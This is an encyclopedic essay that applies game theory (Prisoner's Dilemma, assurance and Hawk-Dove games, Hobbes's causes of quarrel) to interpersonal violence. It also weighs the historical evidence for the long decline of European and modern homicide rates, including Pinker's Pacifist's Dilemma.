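# Game-theoretic explanations of cooperation and of the decline in interpersonal violence

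## Games, equilibria and Hobbes's three causes of quarrel

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It was developed around the middle of the twentieth century, at first mainly for economics and military planning. Social scientists and biologists have since applied it to many kinds of conflict, including interpersonal violence, which is the physical harm that individuals or small groups do to one another, as distinct from war and state violence. Scholars have used the theory to explain why people attack one another when all of them would gain from peace, and why killing between individuals has become rarer in many societies.

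Suppose two farmers, Adam and Ben, quarrel over a meadow between their farms. There are no police or courts within reach. Tonight each man must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the peace or attack. Attacking means going over in the dark with a brother or two, beating the other man and driving off his cattle. Adam and Ben are the players. Each has two choices, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number that represents how good the outcome is for him. The first number in each cell is Adam's payoff, and the second is Ben's.

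| | Ben keeps the peace | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam keeps the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Adam attacks** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Ben keeps the peace, Adam gets 4 by also keeping the peace and 5 by attacking. If Ben attacks, Adam gets 0 by keeping the peace and 2 by attacking. Whatever Ben does, Adam does better by attacking, and game theorists call such a choice dominant. The same is true for Ben, so both attack and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by keeping the peace.

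An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his own choice. Mutual attack is an equilibrium because a man who turned peaceful on his own would reduce his payoff from 2 to 0. Under mutual peace, either man could raise his payoff from 4 to 5 by attacking, so mutual peace is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium therefore need not be good for any of the players.

A game with payoffs in this order is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by "defecting" (here, attacking) whatever the other does, yet both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for discovering the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name. In it, two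 prisoners in separate cells each do better by confessing, although both would do better if both kept silent.

### Gain, safety and reputation

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), asked how people would live with no "common power to keep them all in awe". He thought people were roughly equal, because even the weakest man can kill the strongest by a trick or with the help of others. Strength alone therefore keeps nobody safe. Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, in which men attack for gain; "diffidence", an old word for distrust, in which they attack for safety; and glory, in which they attack for reputation. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace this list to the Greek historian Thucydides, who gave greed, fear and honour as the motives for war.

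Pairing Hobbes's causes of quarrel with particular games is a modern convenience, but it is useful because the games have different remedies.

Competition goes with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hobbes's own case is a man who plants, sows and builds, and who must then expect others to come with joined forces and take what he has made. They come because they have nothing to fear except that one man's strength. Trust is no cure here: if Adam were certain that Ben would stay at home, he would still prefer 5 to 4. What helps is a change in the payoffs. Put a penalty of 3 on every attack, and attacking a peaceful neighbour brings 2 in place of 5, while attacking an aggressive one brings −1 in place of 2. Peace is now the dominant choice. (The psychologist Steven Pinker calls his version of this game the Pacifist's Dilemma.)

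To model diffidence, we change only the payoff from an unprovoked attack. Adam and Ben would now get no pleasure from taking a neighbour's cattle, so such an attack is worth only 3 to the attacker.

| | Ben keeps the peace | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam keeps the peace** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Adam attacks** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Peace is now the best reply to peace, though attack is still the best reply to attack. This is the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, mutual peace and mutual attack, and both men prefer the first. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If Adam puts the probability that Ben will keep the peace at *p*, then peace is worth 4*p* to him and attack is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Peace is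 better only when *p* is above two thirds. At even odds Adam attacks, although he wishes Ben no harm and would prefer that both kept the peace. Hobbes called striking first for this reason "anticipation", and models of preemption develop the idea much further. A penalty would work here too, but Adam and Ben could do without one if each had good reason to believe that the other would keep the peace, and that the other believed the same of him.

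A quarrel over glory can begin when one of the two men jostles the other at a crowded fair while people are watching. Each can fight or give way.

| | Ben gives way | Ben fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam gives way** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| **Adam fights** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

The only change from the Prisoner's Dilemma is that the 2 and the 0 have swapped places, so a fight is now worse than backing down. Biologists call this the Hawk-Dove game, and others call it chicken. In one equilibrium Adam fights and Ben gives way, and in another the roles are reversed, so one man does much better than the other even though they are alike in every respect. As in the assurance game, there is also an equilibrium in which both players choose at random with fixed odds. Reassurance does harm here because a man who is sure that the other will yield does better by fighting, and bloodshed comes when each man expects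 the other to back down.

The remedy is a settled rule about who yields, such as the younger man or the one who came second. In theory, even an arbitrary rule can keep the peace. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare treat the game as a possible source of property rights, with the possessor fighting and the newcomer withdrawing. Biologists have looked for such a rule among animals, with mixed results. In *Game theory in biology*, Leimar and McNamara (2023) describe an experiment on speckled wood butterflies, whose males hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The experimenter netted the owner of a patch and released him once another male had settled there, and the new owner won every time. But later observers of the same species found that a returning owner usually took his patch back. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners in general tend to win mainly because they are stronger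 or want the place more.

The Hawk-Dove table doesn't explain why men fight over what Hobbes called trifles, "a word, a smile, a different opinion". Nothing in a single meeting makes a smile worth 5, so the value must come from how other people will treat the winner and the loser afterwards.

### What a payoff may contain

The payoffs in these tables rank outcomes by whatever the player cares about, which may be goods or safety, but also pride, revenge or his neighbour's welfare. The course slides *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) define a "self-interested" agent as one who has his own view of which states of the world he likes and acts on it, so he need not care only about himself. *Hobbes and game theory revisited* (Eggers, 2011) points out that a man driven by hatred can act as rationally, in this sense, as a prudent one, provided that he is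 consistent and chooses suitable means.

How each man values the other's result can change the game. If each man in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma cares half as much about the other's result as about his own, mutual peace is worth 4 + 2 = 6 to each, and attacking a peaceful neighbour only 5. Being attacked while peaceful is worth 2.5, and mutual attack 3. These are the payoffs of an assurance game. Sympathy of this strength removes greed as a motive for attack but leaves fear, so two fairly kind men may still fight. Envy has the opposite effect. If each man in the assurance game subtracts half of the other's result from his own, an unprovoked attack is worth 3 and mutual peace only 2, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

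This notion is so elastic that anyone can "explain" a killing afterwards by supposing that the killer valued it highly. The explanation has content only if we have evidence of what the killer wanted apart from the act itself.

### Which game is the state of nature?

Philosophers have argued for half a century over which of these games, if any, fits Hobbes's state of nature, the condition of people without a government. *Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn 2021) surveys the debate. John Rawls and David Gauthier took the state of nature to be a Prisoner's Dilemma. But this reading makes everyone an aggressor at heart, whereas Hobbes wrote of men who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". His first law of nature also counts against it, because it says that every man ought to seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it, and may use the means of war when he cannot. Baliga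 and Sjöström observe that this law in effect describes the assurance game, and Michael Moehler has defended the assurance reading at length.

Eggers replies that no single payoff table fits, because Hobbes described two sorts of people. "Moderates" want only what they need to live, while "dominators" enjoy conquest for its own sake. Two dominators face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and two moderates face an assurance game. When a moderate meets a dominator, the dominator attacks whatever the moderate does, and the moderate, foreseeing this, attacks too. Eggers adds that some contests fit none of these patterns. If two starving men find only enough food for one, there is no peaceful outcome that both prefer. He argues that the existence of such contests is what starts the general fear.

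A harder problem is explaining why moderates would not settle on the assurance game's peaceful equilibrium. Eggers answers that people who fear death will choose the option with the least bad worst case, which in the table above is attack (2 at worst, against 0). This is not wholly convincing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that such caution suits a contest in which each player gains from the other's loss, but suits the stag hunt much less, since there each player may be happy to see the other do well.

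In *Hobbes's State of Nature*, Hun Chung (2015) argues that most models miss what Hobbes considered the main cause of conflict, which is uncertainty about other people rather than their egoism. His model is Bayesian: each player assigns probabilities to the types of person he might face and revises them as evidence comes in. The assurance table can illustrate the idea. Suppose Adam is a moderate and some of his neighbours are dominators, but he cannot tell which. Even if every other moderate keeps the peace, Adam does better to attack once dominators make up more than one third of his neighbours. If an attack on an unprepared man means his death, and the payoff of 0 in the table is therefore replaced by −20, the threshold falls to one in twenty-three. A few dangerous men, or the belief that they exist, can thus lead a whole population of peaceable people to attack one another, and fewer are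 needed the more each person values his life.

Chung proved that war is the only equilibrium if dominators are numerous enough, or if people value their lives highly enough. Schaefer and Sohn object to the first condition because Hobbes derived war from competition and distrust before he mentioned dominators, whom he introduced with the word "also" as a further reason. They object to the second because people who valued life without limit would refuse any act of kindness that carried the slightest risk, which restores the egoism Chung wanted to remove. In Schaefer and Sohn's own model, people care about how their holdings compare with those of others but are unsure how much the others care, and trust breaks down even without dominators.

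This is probably the stronger reading of Hobbes, since his text includes the word "also". But Schaefer and Sohn require a good model to prove that war is inevitable, because Hobbes thought he had proved it. To explain assaults and feuds, a model only has to show that people who prefer peace may still fight, and the assurance game does this once a little doubt is added.

### Repetition and evolution

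So far Adam and Ben have met only once. In a one-off game, neither player can later reward or punish what the other does now. But neighbours meet again, and in a repeated game each man can base his next choice on the other's last one. In early 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in succession, and the players did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Repetition also matters for Hobbes's argument. Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton modelled the state of nature as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If such a game has no known last round and the players care enough about the future, however, peace can be an equilibrium without a sovereign. Many other patterns, including war, can also be equilibria, and Schaefer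 and Sohn complain with some justification that such a model predicts neither peace nor war.

Rational-choice models also assume that players work out what is best for them, given what they believe. Evolutionary models do not need this assumption. In them, behaviour that brings higher payoffs becomes more common, either because those who practise it leave more offspring or because others copy them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, the "evolution" may be a change in beliefs and norms over time. The biologists' counterpart of an equilibrium is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals of one species seldom fight to the death. Leimar and McNamara define a strategy as stable if it meets two conditions once nearly everyone follows it. No rare alternative does better against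 the strategy than the strategy does against itself, and if an alternative does equally well, the strategy does better against that alternative than the alternative does against itself.

In a peaceful village where every household plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with every other, each household gets 4 from a meeting. If one household turns to raiding, it gets 5, and others notice and copy it. Raiding spreads until every meeting yields 2, and a lone household that went back to peace would get 0. Imitation has led the village to the same outcome that players reach by reasoning about dominance. With the payoffs of the assurance game, the result depends on how many households are peaceful at the start. If seven in ten are, peace pays better and spreads, but if only six in ten are, raiding pays better and spreads.

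## How far killing has declined, and how well this is known

Models like these can produce an increase in violence as easily as a decrease, so it matters which way killing has actually gone, how far, and among whom. The usual estimate for western Europe is that the homicide rate, the number of killings per 100,000 inhabitants per year, fell from between 20 and 40 in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Good statistics support the modern figure, but the medieval one comes from scattered court records and rough guesses about population, and some historians think it is nearly worthless.

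### What the rate counts

Most assaults in the past were never recorded. Killings are harder to overlook because, as Pinker writes in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, "a dead body is hard to explain away". Countries also define homicide in much the same way, and separate records of it tend to agree. In *Modernity Strikes Back?* (2008), the criminologist Manuel Eisner compared police counts with death certificates in Finland, Sweden, Italy and England and found correlations between 0.83 and 0.92.

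The homicide rate excludes killings in war, executions, and killings by police officers on duty, so a country could have a low rate even if its government killed many people. The UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* counts deaths in armed conflict separately and gives 37,163 documented civilian deaths for 2025. In most years, homicide kills more people than armed conflict does. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reports in *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* that homicide killed more people that year than armed conflict and terrorism combined.

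It is less certain that homicide rates track violence that does not kill. Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, reports that assault rose and fell with homicide in surveys of victims in the United States and Britain, and in court records from Swedish cities of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. But the two can diverge. In the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), the American rate of aggravated assault for 2025 is higher than in any year from 2013 to 2015, although the murder rate is lower than in all three. Eisner treats homicide as an indicator of serious violence only, which seems right.

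Better medicine may also have lowered the homicide rate even if violence did not decline, since a stabbing counts as a homicide only if the victim dies. The historian Eric Monkkonen proposed estimating the size of this effect from the time between wound and death. He reasoned that even modern doctors could save few of the victims who died within an hour or two, but could save most of those who survived the first day. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about a quarter of homicide victims died at once and another quarter within a day. Saving everyone who lived longer than a day would have halved the city's homicide rate, and saving everyone who did not die at once would have cut it by three quarters. In seventeenth-century Castile, 37 percent died at once and about a third more within a day, so the corresponding reductions are about 30 and 63 percent.

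So medicine might explain a fall in the homicide rate to half its earlier level, or at most to a quarter, but the rate fell to a tenth or less. Medicine also improved too late to explain the fall, since most authors agree that doctors did little for the wounded before the late nineteenth century, when rates in northern Europe were already close to 1 per 100,000. Medicine matters more for recent decades, in which it has probably hidden part of a rise in violence.

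### From one court roll to a European curve

In 1278 a panel of royal justices, called an eyre, sat in London. The justices had to inquire into every homicide since the last eyre, twenty-five years before, and their clerks recorded 145, or 5.8 a year. If London had 40,000 inhabitants, the rate was about 15 homicides per 100,000 people a year.

The weak point is the population estimate of 40,000. With 20,000 inhabitants the rate would have been 29, and with 80,000 only about 7. Historians can easily be wrong by that much about a medieval town, so the difference between a rate of 15 and one of 25 is not very reliable. The contrast with the present is harder to explain by such an error. London would have needed 580,000 people for its rate to be 1, and even around 1500 only Paris, Naples, Milan and Venice had as many as 100,000.

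In 1981 the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr plotted some thirty such estimates for English counties and towns, added modern figures for London, and drew a curve through them. The curve fell from about 20 in the High and Late Middle Ages to 10 around 1600 and 1 in the twentieth century. Eisner thought it daring to assume that a curve based on a few counties held for the Western world, and he tested the assumption by collecting about 390 local estimates from more than ninety publications. They average 32 for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, 41 for the fifteenth, 19 for the sixteenth, 11 for the seventeenth and 3.2 for the eighteenth, and national statistics give 1.4 for the twentieth. Eisner estimated that rates had fallen overall by a factor of between 10 and 50 since the fifteenth century.

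Averages of this kind mix different places in different centuries, so a long series from a single place is better evidence. James Cockburn counted homicide indictments in Kent from 1560 to 1985 and found that the rate fell roughly tenfold, from 3–6 per 100,000 people a year to 0.3–0.7. Pieter Spierenburg found that Amsterdam's rate fell from about 50 in the fifteenth century to about 1 in the nineteenth.

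### Where, when and among whom

Eisner's regional averages differ mainly in their timing. An asterisk marks a figure that comes from fewer than five estimates.

| Period | England | Netherlands and Belgium | Scandinavia | Germany and Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 23 | 47 | – | 37 | 56* |
| 15th century | – | 45 | 46 | 16 | 73* |
| 16th century | 7 | 25 | 21 | 11 | 47 |
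| 1600–1649 | 6 | 6* | 24 | 11 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 7* | 12* |
| 1800–1824 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1875–1899 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

England and the Low Countries went first. Around 1600 Stockholm and Turku still had rates between 30 and 60, but killing in Scandinavia fell fast from about 1620, and by 1754 the Swedish national rate was 1.3. In Italy the steep fall came only after the middle of the nineteenth century. In the early 1880s the district of Milan had a rate of 3.6 and the district of Palermo one of 45.1, about the same as the fifteenth-century averages for the Low Countries and Scandinavia. (Whether these dates fit the growth of effective states is a separate question.)

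Killings of men fell proportionally more than killings of women, and killings outside the family fell proportionally more than those within it. Women made up about 7 percent of homicide victims between the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the overall rate was roughly 30 per 100,000 inhabitants, and 27 percent in the eighteenth century, when the rate was roughly 3. These figures imply that killings of men fell from about 28 to 2.2 per 100,000 inhabitants, while killings of women fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In thirteenth-century England, about 5 percent of killings took place within the family, and the overall rate was 22. By the 1850s and 1860s, the share was 55 percent and the rate was 1. Family killings therefore fell by half, from 1.1 to 0.55, while all other killings fell from about 21 to 0.45.

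The decline, then, was mostly in fatal fights between men who knew each other, in public places, over insults or disputed rights. In sixteenth-century Arras, 45 percent of ninety recorded homicides happened in or just outside a tavern. This finding is more reliable than the homicide rates in one respect, because the share of victims who were women can be calculated without estimating the population. However, if medieval courts overlooked killings inside the household, the change was smaller than it looks.

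Killers changed little in age and sex, but their social rank did change. Throughout eight centuries, women usually made up between 5 and 12 percent of violent offenders, and the peak age was always in the twenties. In Venice between 1324 and 1406, nobles were about 4 percent of the population but 22 percent of those brought before the courts for assault, and their share of murders was in proportion to their numbers. In Sardinia, some 6,000 nobles committed 51 recorded homicides between 1767 and 1789, or 37 per 100,000 a year, about the same rate as the whole island. In Amsterdam, by contrast, Spierenburg found that wealthy, churchgoing citizens had given up violence after 1620, while poorer men went on fighting with knives. Eisner infers that elites withdrew from violence faster than other people did, but he offers this as a hypothesis based on a few scattered studies. Nobody has followed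 the rank of offenders in one place over several centuries.

A game-theoretic explanation therefore has to account above all for why young men stopped fighting one another in public, and perhaps for why the rich stopped first.

### The case against the long decline

In *Hard numbers?* (2021), Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues examined Eisner's database and the records behind it, and concluded that nobody has yet proved a long-term decline in killing since the Middle Ages.

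They object partly to the mixture of sources. English coroners' inquests count victims, while indictments count the accused. Medieval German towns listed the people they had banished, many of whom had fled before trial, and Swedish and Finnish officials listed the fines that killers paid. When historians move from one type of record to another, the rate can change even if people's behaviour has not. The drop from 37 to 16 in Germany and Switzerland is probably an example, since Eisner himself attributed it to a switch from lists of banished men to court proceedings. Legal categories also changed. From the late eighteenth century, English and Scottish courts increasingly treated deaths from careless cart-driving as manslaughter, whereas modern homicide figures would leave such deaths out.

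Even for England, the best-documented country, almost no usable records survive from about 1350 to 1559. The fall from 23 to 7 in the table happened during this period, so no one can say when it began or whether it was gradual.

The most damaging charge is that researchers have preferred high medieval figures. For Oxford in the 1340s, Carl Hammer had coroners' rolls covering six years. He dropped the first and last years, which listed fewer killings, as incomplete. Using a population of about 6,000, he calculated a rate of 110, which Gurr then adopted. For Nuremberg, Martin Schüßler calculated rates between 20 and 65 but left out years with no recorded killings, even though the records for many of those years list other crimes. Schwerhoff and colleagues included these years and got an average of 7.5 over eighty years. Eisner's database also leaves out three provinces of northern Sweden where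 the rate never exceeded 4 in the sixteenth century. It includes many Scandinavian towns, although over 95 percent of people in Sweden and Finland lived in the countryside. Some of these towns were tiny. Vadstena, with about 400 inhabitants, reached a rate of 120 in the seventeenth century, which amounts to one killing every two years.

Errors in population figures also distort homicide rates. In his early work on the English counties, Cockburn assumed that Hertfordshire had at most 12,000 inhabitants in the late sixteenth century and Sussex about 28,000. Newer estimates of about 58,000 and 103,000 reduce Hertfordshire's rate for the early seventeenth century from 17.4 to 3.6, and that of Sussex from 8.9 to 2.4. For Augsburg, historians used a single population figure for 1338 to 1399, although the Black Death reached the city in 1349 and may have killed a third of the inhabitants. Large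 towns also had many boatmen, carters and soldiers from elsewhere, who were involved in some of the recorded killings but were not counted in the population.

### How much of the decline is secure

Eisner had anticipated several of these objections in 2003. He argued that random errors matter little when hundreds of estimates from different kinds of record show the same pattern and the fall is tenfold or more rather than 50 percent. He also pointed out that court records understate the decline, because they included a larger share of killings as prosecution improved. In late medieval and early modern Amsterdam, perhaps as few as one homicide in ten brought a suspect to trial. The sociologist Wolfgang Knöbl later challenged the critics to explain why the errors should all exaggerate the decline.

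The cases of Oxford and Nuremberg are a fair answer to Knöbl. If scholars discard low early figures and keep high ones, the error is systematic, and collecting more estimates will not cancel it. But the critics do not show that this error outweighs the undercount from killings that never reached a court. Some of their corrections also change the timing of the decline without eliminating it. Lower rates for Hertfordshire and Sussex around 1600 imply a smaller fall in the centuries afterwards and a larger one in the centuries before. The critics also describe the newer population estimates for the Middle Ages as lower than the old ones, and a smaller population means a higher homicide rate for the same number of killings.

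The London roll of 1278 gives a homicide rate of 14.5, which can be roughly adjusted for accidents and modern medicine. In a similar roll for Huntingdonshire, about 90 percent of the recorded homicides were definite acts of aggression. If a tenth of the London cases were accidents, and modern medicine would have saved half of the remaining victims, the rate drops to about 6.5, still more than five times the English average for the late twentieth century. The rate has therefore very likely fallen several-fold since the thirteenth century, at least in London, but the estimate of a fiftyfold fall depends on the least reliable numbers in the database.

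Most of the decline in Cologne must have come after 1700. Schwerhoff and colleagues used the city's register of unusual deaths to calculate homicide rates of 10.7 for 1468–1481, 13.3 for 1574–1582 and 8 for 1699–1718. The first figure is only about a quarter of Eisner's average for the fifteenth century, and the rate changed little over the next two hundred years or so.

Both sides accept that killing seems to have become rarer in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Schwerhoff and colleagues concede this on evidence from Sussex, Cheshire, London, Frankfurt and Stockholm, with a similar tendency in Amsterdam. Official statistics from the nineteenth century onwards leave little room for dispute. An explanation of the decline therefore has a sound factual basis if it concerns north-western Europe after about 1600. Explanations that depend on how violent the fourteenth century was, or on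 a steady decline from that level, are much less secure.

### The rise after 1960 and the latest figures

The homicide rate in western Europe reached its lowest known level around 1950, between 0.4 and 0.6 per 100,000 people a year. From about 1960 to the early 1990s it roughly doubled in several countries, and recorded assault and robbery increased far more. Eisner found that violence between men in public places accounted for most of this rise, as it had for most of the earlier fall. Killing had also increased in England, Scandinavia and France between the 1580s and the 1610s, and in the industrial districts of northern England and Scotland in the first half of the nineteenth century. These reversals are hard to explain with any theory that relies only on slow causes such as the growth of states and markets, including Norbert Elias's theory of a "civilizing process", because states and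 markets kept growing while violence rose.

Reliable worldwide estimates cover only a few decades. UNODC builds them from figures that governments submit, and they are weakest for sub-Saharan Africa. According to the UN Statistics Division, the world rate stayed at around 6 in the decade before 2015 and then fell by 14 percent, from 5.9 in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024. Regional rates for 2024 range from 0.9 in eastern and south-eastern Asia to 11.7 in sub-Saharan Africa and 19.3 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The rate in Latin America and the Caribbean is close to Gurr's figure for medieval England, even though the region has modern hospitals. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*, four in five victims worldwide are male, and the female rate has fallen only half as fast as the male rate. The European decline showed the same imbalance. Killing has increased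 in some places, including Haiti, where it rose sharply between 2020 and 2024.

In the United States, homicide rose in the 1960s and fell in the 1990s. The FBI gives a murder rate per 100,000 people of 4.4 for 2014, 6.6 for both 2020 and 2022, and 4.1 for 2025. The 2025 rate ties 1955 and 1956 as the lowest since the bureau's estimates began in 1936, and the 18.5 percent drop from 2024 is the largest in the series. Murder fell in places of every size, from the biggest cities to rural counties. Preliminary FBI figures for January to June 2026 show 23 percent fewer murders than in the same months of 2025. If that decline held for the whole year, the rate would be about 3.2. *Homicide rates in the US are nearing a historic low* (Tubman, 2026) reports a fall of 18 percent over the same six months in thirty large cities.

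"Lowest on record" refers to the FBI's count of murder and non-negligent manslaughter. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, separately tracks homicide, a broader category. In that series, a few years in the 1950s had slightly lower rates than 2025, according to the crime analyst Jeff Asher, quoted in *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (Kaste 2026). The U.S. rate of 4.1 is still about twice Canada's 1.9.

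## Attack for gain and the Pacifist's Dilemma

The best-known attempt to explain the decline of violence with game theory is *The Pacifist's Dilemma*, part of the last chapter of Pinker's (2011) book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Pinker gave the Prisoner's Dilemma new labels and payoffs, then argued that five historical developments had each changed the payoffs in favour of peace. He applied the argument to violence of every kind, from murder to world war. The table below shows his version of the game, with Adam and Ben as the players.

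| | Ben keeps the peace | Ben attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam keeps the peace** | 5, 5 | −100, 10 |
| **Adam attacks** | 10, −100 | −50, −50 |

Adam and Ben each score 5 for peace, 10 for victory, −100 for defeat and −50 for war. If Ben is peaceful, Adam scores 5 points more by attacking than by staying peaceful. If Ben attacks, Adam loses 50 fewer points by attacking too. The same is true for Ben, so attack is the dominant strategy for both men, and they end up with −50 each, 55 points less than in peace.

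For Pinker, a further tragedy is that the victim loses far more than the attacker gains. Compared with peace, a successful attack gains the attacker 5 points and loses the victim 105. An observer who added up the two men's payoffs would rank peace (10) far above a one-sided attack (−90) and war (−100).

Although this is a model of attack for gain, greed accounts for only the 5 points a man gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. With these payoffs, fear accounts for ten times as much, the 50 points he saves by not being caught unprepared when the other man attacks. If Adam thinks Ben will keep the peace with probability *p*, attacking is better for Adam by 50 − 45*p* points. It is still 5 points better when he is certain that Ben will be peaceful.

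### A state that punishes attackers

Suppose a government imposes a penalty *f* on every attacker, whatever the other man did. Once *f* exceeds 5, peace is the best reply to peace, but it becomes the best reply to attack, and therefore dominant, only when *f* exceeds 50. Between 5 and 50 the men are in an assurance game, and peace is the better choice if the probability that the other man is peaceful exceeds (50 − *f*)/45. For a penalty of 15, that threshold is 78 percent. Men who trust each other less than this will still fight and get −65 each instead of −50, so a moderate penalty can leave distrustful men worse off than they would be with no government.

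Pinker sets the penalty at "three times the advantage of aggressing over being peaceful". Read literally, this penalty varies from cell to cell of the table. The advantage of attacking a peaceful opponent is 5, so the penalty is 15 and victory is worth −5. The advantage of attacking an attacker is 50, so the penalty is 150 and war is worth −200. Peace is then dominant, because even defeat at −100 is better than war at −200. If the penalty is 15 in both cells, the result is the assurance game instead.

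The scaled penalty would be odd for a court to impose, because it would punish a man who fought an attacker ten times as heavily as one who attacked a peaceful neighbour, whereas courts commonly excuse self-defence. If the government instead punishes only attacks on peaceful people, war stays at −50 and no penalty makes peace dominant. The required probability that the other side is peaceful becomes 50/(45 + *f*), or 83 percent for a penalty of 15.

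Pinker's verbal account also fits the assurance game better. *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (Pinker, 2013) argues that punishment cancels the gain a would-be attacker expects, which in turn makes his potential victim less tempted to strike first. This second effect matters only if people might still attack out of fear once they have no reason to attack for gain. Under the scaled penalty they would not, since Adam would keep the peace even if he knew that Ben would attack him.

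The penalty must also fall on the right people. Pinker warns that a brutal government, which adds penalties to all four cells, may do as much harm as it prevents. Taking 15 from every payoff leaves everyone worse off, and attack is still better than peace by the same 5 or 50 points. If attackers lose 15 and peaceful people lose 10 through false arrests and extortion, the effective penalty is only 5, and even someone sure that his neighbour will be peaceful is indifferent between peace and attack. Weak enforcement also lowers the effective penalty. If only one killer in ten comes to trial, as may have been the case in early modern Amsterdam, a punishment worth 150 becomes an expected penalty of 15.

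### Trade

Trade adds a gain *g* to mutual peace and doesn't change the other three outcomes. Peace is the best reply to peace once *g* exceeds 5. It is never the best reply to attack, because a man whose neighbour attacks gets −100 if he is peaceful and −50 if he attacks too, whatever the value of *g*. War therefore remains an equilibrium, and peace is the better choice only if the probability that the other man is peaceful exceeds 50/(45 + *g*). This threshold is 91 percent with a gain of 10 and one half with a gain of 55. Knowt's *Forces Behind the Decline of Violence*, an anonymous set of study notes on Pinker's chapter, gives Pinker's figure for the gain as 100, which lowers the threshold to 34 percent. Even with a gain of 1,000, it would be about 5 percent.

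Pinker grants that defeat is just as disastrous with commerce as without it. But he goes too far in saying that commerce "takes that worry off the table" because the adversary also profits from exchange and so has no incentive to attack. Ben has no reason to attack if he expects peace from Adam, but if he expects an attack, striking still leaves him 50 points better off than staying peaceful. Trade can also make plunder more attractive, because a merchant has more to steal than a man who grows only what he eats. If the value of victory rises by some amount, the gain from trade must exceed 5 by at least that amount before peace is the best reply even to peace.

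Trade and punishment together lower the required probability more than either does alone. With a flat penalty *f* and a trading gain *g*, the required probability is (50 − *f*)/(45 + *g*). It is 78 percent with a penalty of 15 alone, 67 percent with a gain of 30 alone, and 47 percent with both.

### Pride, sympathy and reason

By "feminization" Pinker means both the growing influence of women and the retreat of manly honour among men. As an illustration, he supposes that 80 percent of the gain from victory and of the loss from defeat is "the swelling and bruising of the male ego", which women making the same choice would not feel. Victory is then worth 2 and defeat −20, while peace stays at 5 and war at −50. Staying peaceful becomes the dominant choice, since 5 beats 2 if the other side is peaceful and −20 beats −50 if it attacks. Any cut of more than half would have the same effect. At exactly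 half, victory equals peace and defeat equals war, so both comparisons change at the same point and there is no intermediate stage at which the best choice depends on trusting the other side.

This depends on Pinker's assumption that the losses from war come from something other than pride. If pride also accounted for 80 percent of the loss from war, war would be worth −10 and attack would again be the best reply to attack. Peace would then be the better choice only if the other player were at least 77 percent likely to be peaceful. Pinker's assumption is reasonable for a fight that leaves both men injured and neither humiliated.

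The lure of victory must shrink along with the shame of defeat. If only the shame shrinks, the payoffs are 5 for peace, 10 for victory, −20 for defeat and −50 for war. That is a Hawk-Dove game, in which a neighbour known to be peaceable invites attack. In *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, the political scientist Braumoeller makes a similar point about war, arguing that more peaceful preferences need not bring more peace, because other people respond to them. In 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia largely because it believed, mistakenly, that the other powers would stay out. Braumoeller also cites a model by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff in which countries that become less willing to fight end up fighting more. The objection applies when the prospect of resistance deters an attacker, but not to Pinker's original table, where Ben attacks whatever he expects Adam to do.

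Sympathy also changes the payoffs, by making each man care about the other's. Pinker takes the extreme case, in which each adds the other's payoff to his own. Peace is then worth 10, victory and defeat −90 each, and war −100, so peace is the dominant choice. Even if Ben attacks, Adam does better not to fight back, because fighting back would save him 50 points but lose Ben 60, and he now minds Ben's loss as much as his own. Pinker calls such a complete fusion of interests unattainable and hopes instead for smaller increments of concern, such as pangs of guilt.

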